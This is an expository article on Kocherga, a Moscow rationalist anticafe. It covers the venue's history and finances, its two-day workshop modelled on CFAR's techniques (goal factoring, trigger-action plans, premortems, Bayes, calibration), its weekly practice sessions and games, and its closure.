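# Kocherga's applied-rationality workshops, courses and practice sessions in Moscow

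## How Kocherga came to teach CFAR's techniques

Kocherga was a meeting place in Moscow where, from 2015 until the COVID-19 pandemic, members of the city's rationalist community held talks, discussion evenings and practice sessions. They also sold training in applied rationality, the practice of techniques meant to make people's beliefs more accurate and their actions better suited to their goals. Their main product was a two-day workshop modeled on the residential workshops that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American nonprofit, had run since 2012.

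Slava Matyukhin founded Kocherga with Pion Gaibaryan and ran it full-time. He had never attended a CFAR workshop when he wrote the fullest account of the venue, *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow* (Matyukhin, 2018), which covers its history, programme and finances. He wrote it to ask English-speaking readers for donations, so he had a reason to present Kocherga favourably, though he was also frank about its losses.

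### LessWrong and CFAR

"Rationalist" here refers to a movement that has little to do with Descartes. Kleske's critical primer *Rationalists* (2026) traces it to internet forums of the early 2000s and to the idea that people could use decision theory and Bayesian reasoning to overcome the systematic errors of judgment documented by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Bayesian reasoning means revising degrees of belief by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. The movement's founding figure, the self-taught AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote a long series of blog essays known as the Sequences and a Harry Potter fan novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. LessWrong is the movement's community blog, and local groups of its readers meet under the same name.

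Gaibaryan, a philosophy graduate, did not think Yudkowsky's ideas were original, but she valued his work in popularising them. She told HSE University, the Moscow university where she took her master's degree, that anyone with her training would see the parallels with Russell, Popper and cognitive psychology.

In the same interview she defined rationality as the ability to make the best decisions, and divided it into two kinds. Epistemic rationality concerns which tools to use when learning about the world, and it produces a model of some part of the world that is good enough to make forecasts. Instrumental rationality is the skill of applying that knowledge to real tasks. Her example was a person who failed to get up at seven yesterday and the day before, and concludes that they cannot do it at all. The conclusion does not follow, and believing it will make the person stop trying.

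CFAR worked from the same two aims. Its *Applied Rationality Workshops* gives the goals of the Sequences as "Form true beliefs" and "Achieve one's goals", and describes CFAR's founders as "extreme fans" of the essays and the Harry Potter novel. They wanted to find out what happened when people practised the ideas together in a room. CFAR told prospective participants in 2022 that its techniques had mixed origins. Trigger-action plans, of the form "when X happens, I will do Y", came straight from academic psychology. Focusing, a way of attending to vague bodily feelings, came from the psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin. CFAR's staff devised others, including Goal Factoring, in which a person separates the aims behind an activity and looks for better ways to reach each.

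From 2012 to early 2020, CFAR ran about sixty workshops, each four and a half days long. A place cost $3,900, according to CFAR's later account. Most LessWrong readers in Moscow would have found the workshops difficult to attend because of the price and because they were taught in English and held abroad.

### The Moscow meetups, 2012–2014

There was some LessWrong activity in Moscow in 2011, but the group's continuous history began in May 2012, when an organiser who posted as Yuu first gathered readers. They met in a Subway restaurant and talked mostly about the Russian translation of the Sequences. By the autumn, eight to ten people were coming, and Yuu had decided that the group had plenty of theory and needed exercises. CFAR's staff helped to adapt some. Few members spoke English well enough to attend a CFAR workshop, so the group had to recreate in Russian whatever it wanted from CFAR.

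Calibration was one of the first things they practised. A person is well calibrated if, of the claims they hold with 70% confidence, about 70% turn out true. The organiser read out ten true-or-false statements, and the participants wrote down their confidence in each answer. They then compared their average confidence with their score. In Yuu's example, a participant's confidence averaged 0.73 and their score was 0.65 (six right, three wrong, and half a point for an answer held at 50%). Yuu took this as a sign of good calibration, but ten questions are too few to show that, because luck alone would typically move a perfectly calibrated person's score by more than 0.1 in either direction. Another LessWrong reader objected at the time that ten rounds proved little.

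Participants also learned to check their stated confidence in a claim by imagining two bets with the same prize. One bet paid if the claim was true, and the other paid at random with a probability equal to their stated confidence. Someone who preferred the random bet had probably overstated their confidence.

Matyukhin, who worked at the Russian search company Yandex, joined in January 2013 and could offer a room in its office. The notice *Moscow* gave the new address for the meeting of 19 January 2013 and announced that a calibration session would come next. According to Matyukhin, attendance rose after the move from 8–10 people to 30–40 by mid-2014, and on some days reached 50. He recalled that Kocherga never matched that level at a single meeting, partly because its rooms were too small.

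By then the meetups had become long and varied, starting at two in the afternoon and sometimes ending at night. The group's announcement for 22 June 2014, *Moscow meet up*, listed reports on paradoxes, nootropics, modes of discussion and extraterrestrial intelligence, followed by Fallacymania, a game members had invented about logical fallacies.

The organisers also tried several times to run a prediction market, in which people trade on the outcome of future events, but the members soon lost interest. Matyukhin still wanted them to bet on their beliefs, so the group made up a currency for wagers between two people and named it the "yudcoin", after Yudkowsky. At first a yudcoin was whatever cheap object the organisers had chosen that day, such as a pasta tube, a button or a rubber band.

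At the end of 2014 the group made its first serious attempt to organize a workshop like CFAR's, but the attempt failed. Matyukhin blamed "some drama" and the departure of key members, without explaining what the drama was about.

### A venue with a workshop as its purpose

While the workshop was falling through, Matyukhin and Gaibaryan began to plan a permanent venue for the community. Matyukhin dated the decision to the end of 2014 and Gaibaryan to 2015. She was then finishing a master's degree, with a thesis on the philosophy of education. She entered a doctoral programme, fell ill and gave it up, and then realised that she had wanted to work on the venue after graduate school anyway.

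The founders gave somewhat different reasons for opening Kocherga. Gaibaryan told HSE University that LessWrong's Moscow group had been meeting wherever it could and needed a space. She described Kocherga as "an ideological institution with the elements of a business project". Matyukhin wrote that running workshops was "our original goal for Kocherga". He was looking back after three years, when the workshops were the achievement he most wanted donors to notice, so he may have overstated their place in the original plan. But the group had tried and failed to run a workshop in 2014, before it had a venue, which supports his account. Workshops also fit his wider aims. He called the mission "raising the sanity waterline", LessWrong's phrase for improving the general standard of reasoning in a society, and insisted that the goal was not a happy community but "[c]hanging the world". Teaching strangers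 might serve that goal in a way that a social club would not.

The founders found an affordable semi-basement under a block of flats by August 2015 and opened it to the public that September. It had four rooms, the largest of which seated twenty people comfortably and could fit up to forty. *Kocherga* is Russian for a fireplace poker, an allusion to the one Ludwig Wittgenstein supposedly brandished at Karl Popper during an argument in Cambridge in 1946.

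Kocherga was an anticafe, a café that charges for time instead of food and drink. The Moscow Times' *Anti-Cafes Develop As Outlets for Youth* described a growing number of them in the city, opened by people who hoped to start a trend in how Muscovites spent their spare time. Kocherga charged 2.5 roubles a minute, about four US cents, or $40–80 for a monthly pass. The price included tea, coffee, biscuits, board games and most events.

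The model let the community stay open to anybody who walked in, but it brought in little money. Matyukhin estimated that an ordinary café took in about $10 an hour from each customer and an anticafe $2–2.50, though both faced similar rents because they competed for the same premises. He said other anticafes survived by cutting prices and packing their rooms with students who came for video games. He refused to go that far. Kocherga also turned away outsiders who proposed art classes, poetry evenings and yoga, even though friends told him dozens of times that broader events would bring in more people. He feared that Kocherga would gradually become an ordinary anticafe, and he accepted a smaller income to avoid that.

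His savings covered the difference. Matyukhin had received stock options from Yandex worth somewhere between $50,000 and $100,000, and he wrote that Kocherga could exist for its first three years only because of that money. In 2018 the monthly accounts looked like this:

| Item | US dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Time fees from visitors | 5,000–5,500 |
| Workshops and other training | 1,500–3,500 |
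| Rent | 3,500 |
| Salaries | 1,700 |
| All expenses, including Matyukhin's own living costs | about 8,700 |

Kocherga usually lost $1,000 to $3,000 a month. Training, which the founders had opened the place to offer, brought in between a fifth and two fifths of revenue. Visitors who paid by the minute to spend time there and drink tea brought in more.

The workshops began in 2016, with four in Moscow that year. Gaibaryan started work as a rational-thinking coach at about the same time. The organisers had no first-hand experience of CFAR's teaching, so they built their course mostly from online posts about CFAR's techniques and from the research behind them. They got CFAR's handbook only in the winter of 2017–18, after more than a year of teaching. Direct contact came later, after Matyukhin published his account, when a commenter told him that people at CFAR were keen to discuss his curriculum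 and suggested that Kocherga's alumni come to a CFAR workshop in Prague. He replied that he had already applied, had asked for financial aid and was waiting to hear.

### Plans for growth, and the closure

In August 2018 Matyukhin had two or three months of cash left, but he wanted to build a team of 8–10 instructors who would train 300–500 students a year. Kocherga had taught a little over 150 people in its paid courses and workshops in three years, so this meant teaching six to ten times as many people a year. He also hoped to open spaces in other Russian cities, publish books and an online course, and begin research into whether the training changed people's lives. He admitted that he had been overconfident two years in a row about when Kocherga would break even.

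Matyukhin thought that another $1,000 a month in donations would improve Kocherga's odds of survival, and that $2,000 would ensure it unless the landlord, who was trying to sell the premises, found a buyer who wanted them empty. That winter he applied to two programmes connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Both turned him down, he said in early 2019. Shortly afterwards, a grant came from a third source, the Long-Term Future Fund.

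None of the expansion survived the next few years. In about 2024 or 2025, a reader of the 2018 account asked whether Kocherga was still active, and Matyukhin replied that it was not. He said the founders had closed the physical space during the pandemic and continued online for about two years. He left the country after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the project had been "mostly dead since then". The organisers had shut down the last chats and archived the website a few months before his reply. He sometimes thought of writing a post-mortem but was not sure he ever would.

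CFAR stopped at nearly the same time. The pandemic had made its core activity, in-person workshops, impossible, and its staff described the organisation as "on sabbatical" when answering an online question, *How is it going with CFAR*. Anna Salamon, who had often been in charge of CFAR, also changed her mind in 2020 about which kinds of organisation could make things better, as she wrote in a fundraising post that CFAR published in December 2025. She now thought that the old workshops had too often tried to do something "to" their guests, and had valued those guests too much for what they might contribute to work on AI risk. Donors concerned with AI risk had supplied most of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020. Kocherga had no such donors, and when its rooms closed it lost the time fees that had been most of its income.

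CFAR later spoke of "about five years of hibernation", though it ran a short series of free workshops near Prague in autumn 2022. *November 2025 workshop pilot program* describes the pilot held in California on 5–9 November 2025 as CFAR's first mainline workshop since 2022. A second pilot followed near Austin, Texas, on 21–25 January 2026. One former employee, who had worked at CFAR for three years, publicly advised friends and family to stay away, saying that some of the staff could not be trusted to look after participants. Salamon thought the November workshop was free of the faults that had troubled her.

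In June 2026 CFAR announced another workshop, for 30 September to 4 October in the San Francisco Bay Area. On 3 December *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Kingsley and pregreene, 2026) invited applications for the next one, on 23–27 March 2027. The programme still includes trigger-action plans, Inner Simulator, Goal Factoring and Resolve Cycles, all of which Kocherga used to teach in its semi-basement.

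## What the two-day workshop taught

In 2018 Kocherga's workshop had eight main classes and three bonus sessions, which Matyukhin listed in *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow*:

| Day | Main classes | Bonus sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal factoring; inner simulator; premortems; expected utility | Resolve cycles |
| 2 | Trigger-action plans (TAPs) and deliberate practice; aversion factoring; internal double crux; probabilities | Getting Things Done; recursion |

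Matyukhin named the classes but did not describe the lessons. The best guide to their content is CFAR's *Participant Handbook* (Sabien, 2021). Matyukhin read an earlier copy and found that it agreed with what Kocherga taught, though Kocherga's instructors may have differed from it in detail. Duncan Sabien, once CFAR's curriculum director, wrote the handbook largely by reworking material from Anna Salamon, Val Smith, Dan Keys and other staff, as he explained in *CFAR Participant Handbook now available to all*.

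Five of the eleven sessions were for planning: goal factoring, the inner simulator, premortems, TAPs and Getting Things Done. Aversion factoring, internal double crux and resolve cycles were more for "debugging", CFAR's word for fixing recurring personal problems. The classes on expected utility and probabilities covered the mathematics of choosing and forecasting.

### From an intention to a habit

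Goal factoring starts with something a person does or is considering, preferably something that takes a lot of money, time or effort, or whose purpose has become unclear. Suppose Olga, an office worker, has paid for a gym since January and gone twice. She first has to accept that she might keep the membership or cancel it, because if she has already decided, she will only look for reasons to support her decision. Then she writes down what she wants from the gym: a healthier back, better sleep and an hour away from screens.

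To check the list, Olga imagines a button that would give her all three without any exercise. She hesitates to press it, which suggests that the list is incomplete. She realises she had also hoped to see more of a friend who trains there. She adds company to the list, looks for other ways to reach each goal, and tries to combine them. She decides to run in the park near her home, with the friend on Saturdays and alone on Tuesdays.

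CFAR's own example was about marking students' work. *Goal Factoring*, an online version of the handbook's chapter, describes how Valentine Smith, a CFAR cofounder who was also working as a teacher, came to feel that the hours he spent marking were wasted. He listed what marking achieved, including giving students feedback and showing that he cared about them. Among other alternatives, he considered paying someone else to do it, and assigning grades at random to see whether dealing with the complaints took less time than marking. In the end he had the students mark their own tests, solving each problem in black pen and switching to red when he projected the solution. He judged that this kept all six benefits he had identified and greatly reduced the drawbacks.

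The method can fail if people write down goals they wish they had instead of the ones they have. Sabien tells participants to separate wanting to do something from wanting to appear to do it, and to write down whichever is true. Sometimes there is no better alternative, and the person has to give something up.

Olga now runs on Saturdays but keeps skipping Tuesdays. Aversion factoring is meant for this situation. It is based on the idea that only some parts of an activity are unpleasant, never the whole. The participant chooses an activity, checks that it is worth doing, breaks the unpleasantness into parts, traces the cause of each part and deals with them one at a time. Olga finds three parts: her knees ache, she doesn't like the neighbours seeing her red in the face, and she hates leaving a warm flat once she has come home.

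Each part may need a different answer. Aching knees could be a good reason to stop, so she slows down, moves to a softer path and will see a doctor if the pain continues. She decides the neighbours do her no harm and she can get used to them. *Aversion Factoring* gives a similar example, in which Andrew Critch, a CFAR instructor, wanted to climb trees for exercise. He bought dark jeans because climbing dirtied his clothes, and he practised falling because he was afraid of injury. He also disliked having sticky hands afterwards, but instead of preventing the stickiness, he exposed himself to it until the dislike faded. The risk in this technique is that people will train themselves out of an aversion that was protecting them.

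The warm flat is still a problem with the plan, and Kocherga taught two classes on finding such problems in advance. "Inner simulator" is CFAR's name for the quick, intuitive predictions people make from experience, such as what will happen to a laptop balanced on the edge of a table in a busy office. Participants learn to consult these predictions on purpose. They can picture the start of a scene and notice what they expect next, or picture an outcome and notice how much it would surprise them. They can also assume a plan has failed and see what explanation comes to mind.

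Intuitive answers are only as good as the experience behind them. A driver who has never skidded on ice will probably want to slam on the brakes, which is a mistake. Intuition also works poorly with large numbers. In a study that Sabien cites, people offered about as much money to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. Intuition needs something concrete to work on, so Olga should get more from imagining "run in the park at seven on Tuesday" than "exercise more," which she can't picture.

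A premortem applies this to a whole plan. The decision researcher Gary Klein used premortems when advising organisations: he asked people to assume that their project had already failed, and then to explain why. CFAR turned this into a loop that it called Murphyjitsu, after Murphy's law:

1. Choose a goal and set out the plan in concrete steps.
2. Imagine that months have passed with little or no progress, and notice how surprising that feels.
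3. If it is not surprising, think of the most plausible reason for the failure.
4. Change the plan to prevent it, then go back to the second step.

The loop ends when failure would come as a shock. Asking people to be pessimistic does not seem to be enough. In one experiment, 37 psychology students estimated how long their theses would take if everything went as badly as it could. On average, they estimated 48.6 days and took 55.5.

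Olga imagines that it is October and that she has stopped running on Tuesdays. She is not surprised. She came home tired, sat down and started watching a series. So she decides to change at the office and go to the park before going home. She imagines October again, and this time she failed because she kept forgetting to pack her running clothes.

A trigger-action plan can deal with forgetting. The participant chooses a goal, picks a trigger that will happen anyway and an action to follow it, and rehearses the link between them. Olga's plan is "when I put my plate in the sink on Monday evening, I will put my running clothes in my work bag". Sabien recommends closing one's eyes and imagining the whole sequence ten times, and adding only one or two new plans at a time.

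These plans fail either because people do not notice the trigger or because they notice it and do nothing. "Monday evening" would be a poor trigger, since nothing marks its arrival. The action should be small so that people who notice the trigger will act on it. Sabien suggests that someone who wants to use the stairs more should just look towards the stairwell when they feel the metal of the door handle. Looking takes no willpower, and it reminds them that they wanted to climb. If they look every day but never climb, the plan has worked and something else is keeping them off the stairs.

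Kocherga taught TAPs together with deliberate practice, psychologists' term for repeated work on a specific weakness with quick feedback. Matyukhin did not explain why, but the two fit together because a TAP is a habit that needs rehearsal, and a regular trigger can also start a practice session.

### Problems that keep coming back

Suppose Olga packs her running clothes every Monday but still goes straight home on Tuesday. She wants to run but also to sit down, and so far she has treated the second wish as laziness. In internal double crux, she treats it as a source of information.

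The name comes from a CFAR method for two people who disagree. A crux is a belief that would change a person's mind about the main question if it proved false, and a double crux is one that both people share. In the internal version, one person argues both sides. CFAR's handbook uses nearly the same example as Olga's, a person torn between running and watching Netflix.

The participant first gives each side a name it would accept, such as "I deserve rest" in place of "I'm lazy". The side that feels more urgent then explains what the other side is missing about the world, and why it would be bad to let the other side decide alone. The other side says which parts of this seem true and makes its own case. They take turns until each can summarise the other's reasons. Olga's tired side might point out that Tuesday is her longest day at work. Her other side might answer that she is tired partly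 because she sleeps badly without exercise. The exercise can end with a new plan, such as running on Thursdays, or with the old plan without the reluctance.

People get nothing from the technique if they have already decided which side should win. It can also fail when they state a sensible compromise without checking whether either wish has changed. Sabien graded internal double crux "preliminary/tentative", the lowest of the handbook's five levels of confidence. One of his arguments for it is too strong. He writes that if one part of a person believes running will serve their goals and another believes it won't, both cannot be true. But Olga can be right that running would improve her health and also right that it would take away an evening's rest, so she may have to choose even though neither side is mistaken.

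Resolve cycles, the first day's bonus session, were much simpler. The participant picks a problem, sets a timer for five minutes and tries to solve it completely before the time runs out. If that fails, they spend another five minutes listing actions that take five minutes or less, then do the most promising one. Sabien admits this can sound like the advice of someone who does not want to help. He suggests that the short limit lets people stop worrying about whether the effort is worthwhile and consider ideas they would normally dismiss, but he calls all such explanations untested. He also warns that doing several cycles in a row can be exhausting.

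The other two bonus sessions were about keeping up with tasks and keeping up with the techniques. In his 2001 book *Getting Things Done*, the productivity consultant David Allen advises readers to record their tasks in a system they trust, so they don't have to remember them, and to write down the next concrete action for each project and where they will do it. For a person who wants to apply to a university, the next action might be to spend half an hour on its website.

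Matyukhin used the word "recursion" for applying the techniques to the task of learning them. For example, the handbook's chapter on the inner simulator asks participants to imagine that three months have passed since the workshop and they have not yet deliberately used the method. They can then plan against whatever explanation comes to mind.

### The mathematics of choices and forecasts

The class on expected utility covered one theory of how a consistent person would choose between gambles and another of how people really choose. The first came from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. They started from four conditions on a person's preferences:

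- The person can compare any two gambles.
- The preferences do not run in a circle.
- If the person prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the person prefers.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if they had given every outcome a number, its utility, and always took the gamble with the highest expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

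Now take a coin toss that pays $150 on heads and costs $100 on tails. Its expected value in money is 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 100 = +$25, yet many people would refuse it. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, accounts for the refusal. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they stand now, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. In a common version, a gain of *x* has the value *x*^0.88 and a loss of *x* has the value −2.25 × *x*^0.88. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, but with equal weights of one half the bet comes to:

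0.5 × 150^0.88 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100^0.88 ≈ 41.1 − 64.7 ≈ −24

A negative value means that the person turns the bet down. The prize would have to rise to about $251 before they accepted.

Refusing can be rational, because utility is not the same as money and someone who lost $100 might be unable to pay the rent. But few people are in that position. If a person's utility grows with the logarithm of their wealth, a standard assumption under which each extra dollar matters less than the one before, they should take the bet if they own more than $300. The bet is even more attractive to someone who expects many such chances. Over a hundred tosses, the average gain is $2,500 and the probability of losing money overall is under 2%. Kahneman called the habit of judging each decision in isolation "narrow framing", and recommended considering related decisions together.

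The class on probabilities began with reference groups. To forecast how a project will go, one first asks how often similar projects have gone well, and only then considers what is special about this one. Suppose that 20% of similar projects finish on time. The project in question has just met its first milestone, as do 90% of the projects that finish on time and 40% of those that finish late. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of finishing on time:

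P(on time | milestone met) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.50 = 36%

Of 100 such projects, 20 finish on time, and 18 of those meet the milestone. The other 80 finish late, and 32 of those meet it too. So 50 projects meet the milestone, and 18 of them finish on time. Meeting the milestone therefore raises a project's chance of finishing on time from 20% to 36%, but it will still probably be late. If it had missed the milestone, its chance would have fallen to 2 in 50, or 4%.

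The result depends heavily on the choice of reference group, and the theorem does not help with that choice. People who want a favorable estimate can usually find a group that gives them one. If the manager compares the project with the team's own past projects, half of which finished on time, the same milestone raises the chance to 69%.

### How close the course was to CFAR's

When Matyukhin finally read the handbook, he was satisfied with how much Kocherga had got "right". He found no contradictions and thought the two courses covered the same topics, though Kocherga's was shorter and left some things out. But he was judging his own work, and the courses were likely to agree because he had built Kocherga's mostly from posts about CFAR's techniques.

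Only five of the thirteen core classes in CFAR's 2021 handbook appear under the same names in Kocherga's timetable: the inner simulator, TAPs, goal factoring, resolve cycles and internal double crux. Premortems are in the handbook's chapter on the inner simulator. Aversion factoring is in an appendix, although an online edition lists it among the ordinary classes. Getting Things Done overlaps with a CFAR class on building routines that save attention.

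Several of CFAR's core classes have no counterpart in the timetable, including Focusing, Comfort Zone Expansion (small, safe experiments with things a person usually avoids) and Hamming Questions, in which participants ask what the most important problem in their life is and why they are not working on it. Double crux between two people is also missing, though people at Kocherga often used it in discussions at their meetups. So "the same topics" overstates the overlap, but what Kocherga did teach was recognisably CFAR's material.

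Kocherga taught more formal theory than CFAR did. Matyukhin believed that it covered von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory and prospect theory in more detail, but he could not be sure. CFAR's handbook supports his view, since it has no class on expected utility and mentions prospect theory mainly in a reading list. The nearest class, Units of Exchange, is about trading off time, money and effort, and uses no formal theory of choice.

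Matyukhin had also heard that CFAR did not teach Bayes' theorem, which was probably true, at least of the standard classes. The handbook's table of contents lists no class on it, and the chapter on double crux mentions "perfect Bayesian reasoners" only in passing, in a note on why people with the same information should agree. This evidence is not conclusive, because Sabien says the handbook is not the workshop in book form and may omit things that happened outside the classes.

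According to the same introduction, CFAR meant the handbook to remind people of a workshop they had attended, and did not know what would happen to readers who tried to practise from the text alone. They might end up doing something useful or something quite different from what CFAR intended. Kocherga's organisers had taught themselves from written descriptions in much the same way. Matyukhin compared only written materials in 2018, and people in Moscow and California could have followed the same steps and still learned different skills.

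## Workshops, courses and weekly practice: formats and attendance

Kocherga sold its training to individuals, to companies and, in one year, to a summer camp. The figures that Matyukhin gave in *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow* come to this:

| Format | 2016 | 2017 | 2018, to August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day workshop | 4 | 7 (one in Saint Petersburg) | 4 |
| Three-week course | – | 1 | 2 |
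| Corporate workshop | – | 3 | 1 |
| Course for executives (experimental) | – | – | 1 |
| Two-week summer-camp programme | – | 1 | – |

The number of workshops stopped growing after 2017. Kocherga held four in the first eight months of 2018, a rate of six a year, compared with seven in 2017.

Between 6 and 15 people came to each workshop. Matyukhin counted a little over 150 participants in total, excluding the corporate trainings and the camp. He wrote that Kocherga had taught the programme 15 times, including the three-week courses, but he listed 15 two-day workshops plus three courses. If 18 is correct, the average group had eight or nine people.

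In 2018 Kocherga doubled the price of a workshop from $160 to $320 (20,000 roubles). This was about a twelfth of what CFAR charged, though CFAR's workshops lasted more than twice as long. Matyukhin did not notice a significant drop in sales, but he doubted that he could raise the price much further. There were so few workshops that he could hardly have distinguished a loss of two or three people per group from chance. The increase still made sense, because Kocherga would have earned less only if it had lost more than half its paying customers.

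One or two students attended each workshop free or at a large discount, and staff could sometimes attend free. At the new price, a group of ten with two free places brought in $2,560. Kocherga ran about one paid training a month in 2018, so that amount is consistent with Matyukhin's estimate that training earned $1,500–3,500 a month.

The three-week course had the same content as the workshop, but participants came one day a week and did homework in between. Matyukhin did not explain the change. It probably helped people by letting them try a technique in their ordinary lives while they still had a teacher. Olga, who kept forgetting her running clothes, could rehearse a trigger-action plan at a two-day workshop, but she would be on her own if it failed the following week. On the longer course, she could discuss the failure at the next class and work out whether she had missed the trigger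 or ignored it.

The longer format also had drawbacks. People could skip the homework or drop out between classes, and anyone from another city had to travel three times. Matyukhin gave no figures for how many participants finished the course or did the homework.

### The dojos and the weekly timetable

People who did not want to pay for a workshop could practise at Kocherga for the ordinary time fee, which was 300 roubles (about $5) for two hours.

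Participants wanted more practice before the venue opened. At a meetup in Yandex's office, most attendees supported a proposal for fewer lectures and more activities, according to the notice *Moscow existential risks case method epistemic logic*. The organisers planned only one talk for the next meeting. The programme also included a case-based exercise in practical rationality and the first session of a group studying dynamic epistemic logic, which deals with how people's knowledge changes as they receive information. The organisers had already asked members in January 2013, in the notice *Moscow*, to bring their own problems for the group to solve.

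Matyukhin began holding a "practicum" at Kocherga every Friday. Gaibaryan told HSE University that each one focused on a single skill. These were probably the sessions Matyukhin later called rationality dojos, after the halls where people train in martial arts. He led the dojos for two years, then handed them to someone else. By the summer of 2018 they took place on Mondays. One covered premortems, which got much less time at the workshop, where four main classes had to fit into a day.

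The dojo was one of 40–50 events that Kocherga hosted each month. In a typical week people could also practise Street Epistemology on Tuesday, play games on Wednesday, practise nonviolent communication on Thursday, discuss the Sequences on Friday and attend a LessWrong meetup on Sunday. At the time of Gaibaryan's interview, the meetup had taken place only once every three weeks. Matyukhin had written software that announced events on three websites. It cut the time needed to announce each event from 20–30 minutes to about five, which saved roughly 15 hours a month at 45 events.

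The smallest events drew three to five people and the largest 20–30. The receptionist entered the attendance at each event into a program, so these numbers were better than guesses. In the spring of 2019, *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019), the write-up of Kocherga's grant that year, put total attendance at roughly 100 people a week.

It is harder to say how many of them came regularly. Kocherga offered visitors club cards that could track each person's visits, and Matyukhin planned to use this data to study how many people came back, but he had not done so as of August 2018. A dojo that drew ten people every week could have had the same ten getting a lot of practice, or different people each trying one skill once.

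### Talking about beliefs

The best-attended regular event developed from an exercise that the group had used at LessWrong meetups for years, under the names "Belief Investigation" and "Structuring". The organiser divided people into pairs. One person in each pair named a belief to examine, and the two discussed it for a fixed time. Matyukhin liked the exercise because it was easy to organise and people could repeat it almost indefinitely without it losing value.

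In 2017 two members proposed a regular meetup for Street Epistemology, a set of practices for examining a belief in conversation. The questioner asks how confident the other person is, from 0 to 100, and asks about the reasons for that confidence instead of arguing for the opposite view. For example, someone might be 80% sure that a homeopathic remedy cured their hay fever, because the symptoms went away two weeks after they started taking it. The questioner might ask when the pollen season ended and whether the symptoms had gone away in earlier years. The person may then lower their estimate or give a good answer.

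About 20 people came to the Street Epistemology practice every week, more than to any other event at Kocherga. The practice drew little on CFAR. Matyukhin thought Street Epistemology was often more approachable than LessWrong and the Sequences. It usually dealt with religion and pseudoscience and had much in common with the older skeptics' movement, so newcomers did not have to read hundreds of essays first.

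The nonviolent communication sessions also began with a volunteer. In this method, devised by the psychologist Marshall Rosenberg, people say what they observed, how they feel about it, what they need and what they would like the other person to do. Matyukhin ran two one-day trainings in it in 2017. One man offered to hold a session every week and was still doing so more than a year later. Matyukhin wrote that he would love to raise the average level of social skills in the community, and these sessions were the closest thing to social skills training on the weekly timetable.

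The reading club read *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, the book version of the Sequences, and kept notes in Russian on all six volumes. The notes on the first volume, Kocherga's *Карта и территория* ("Map and Territory"), begin with four prompts: what readers would now do differently, what was still unclear, what they disagreed with, and what was new and valuable. Members wrote a summary, a list of questions and a record of the discussion for many of the essays.

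The first prompt got the fewest answers, though some of the early notes include advice under the heading "how to avoid it". The advice for the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long one's projects will take, was to ignore what is unique about a project and find out how long a similar one took. The workshop taught the same thing in its class on probabilities. The notes on later essays in the volume are mostly about what Yudkowsky meant and whether he was right.

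Members were willing to say that Yudkowsky was wrong. In "Bayesian Judo" he describes winning an argument with a religious man at a dinner party. One reader objected that he clearly hadn't changed the man's mind, and compared the victory to beating a baby. The reader also asked what use the technique was against someone with no motive to examine their own beliefs.

### Games

Wednesday's games were also meant as training. In Fallacymania, one team argues for a position using the logical fallacies printed on its cards, while the other team tries to name them from a printed list. *Fallacymania*, a description of the game for English-speaking readers, recommends 4–12 players but allows 3–20. Two members of the Moscow group, Alexander and Yuri, invented the game. Matyukhin named them in April 2015 when he sent the Russian rules to LessWrong's Tel Aviv group, whose members Liran (2015), in *Bias*,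 had asked about games on biases.

Alexander, who posted as Alexander230, later translated this and two other games. The other two were for practising hypothesis testing, according to Alexander's *Custom games that involve skills related to rationality*. In Tower of Chaos, players try to discover a secret rule by arranging people on a Twister mat. Suppose the rule is "more feet than hands on the mat", and a player guesses that it is "two feet and one hand". A player who tries only two feet and one hand will keep believing the wrong guess, because every such arrangement fits the rule. To find the mistake, the player has to try an arrangement that the guess forbids, such as three feet and one hand. In Scientific Discovery, a version of the commercial rule-guessing game Zendo, everyone takes their turns at once.

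The game nights ran for at least two and a half years. *Games in Kocherga club* (2016) announced one for 25 May 2016, and Alexander230's *Games in Kocherga club* (2018) announced another for 28 November 2018. Both began at 19:40.

Members also put on a more elaborate game that cost extra. In April 2017, *Квест-игра «Хогвартс и рациональное мышление»* ("Hogwarts and Rational Thinking") by Alina Gorbatova and Alexander Popov (2017) advertised a three-hour role-playing game for 6–18 people, inspired by Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. Each player had a character with secret goals. Players could trade magical objects, cast spells on one another and solve small rationality tasks that revealed new information, and they could ask a friend for help with any task they found too difficult. A place cost 900 roubles, including tea, biscuits and Kocherga's usual time fee, which at the 2018 rate was 600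 roubles for four hours.

### Calibration and betting

Calibration was one of the Moscow group's first exercises, but it is not on the 2018 workshop timetable. The entry for the class on probabilities lists only reference groups and Bayes' theorem. The instructors may still have included a calibration exercise in that class.

To mark such an exercise, an organiser can group a participant's answers by stated confidence and count how many in each group were right. Here are invented results for 70 true-or-false statements:

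| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Expected if perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 60% | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| 70% | 20 | 13 | 14 |
| 80% | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 18 |
| Total | 70 | 46 | 51 |

This participant's average confidence was 73% and 66% of their answers were right, almost the same figures as in Yuu's example from the early meetups. In the groups up to 80% confidence, the results are within one answer of what they should be, but at 90% the participant should have got 18 right and got only 14. A perfectly calibrated person would do that badly only about 1% of the time, so the participant is probably overconfident when they feel nearly certain. Since they were right 70% of the time in that group, they could try saying "70%" when they feel that way.

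Someone who answers "50%" to every statement will usually look well calibrated but gives no information about which statements are true. The Brier score takes account of both calibration and knowledge. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer, written as a fraction, and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Always answering "50%" scores 0.25. The participant in the table scores 0.236, only slightly better, and would have scored 0.224 by saying 70% in place of 90%.

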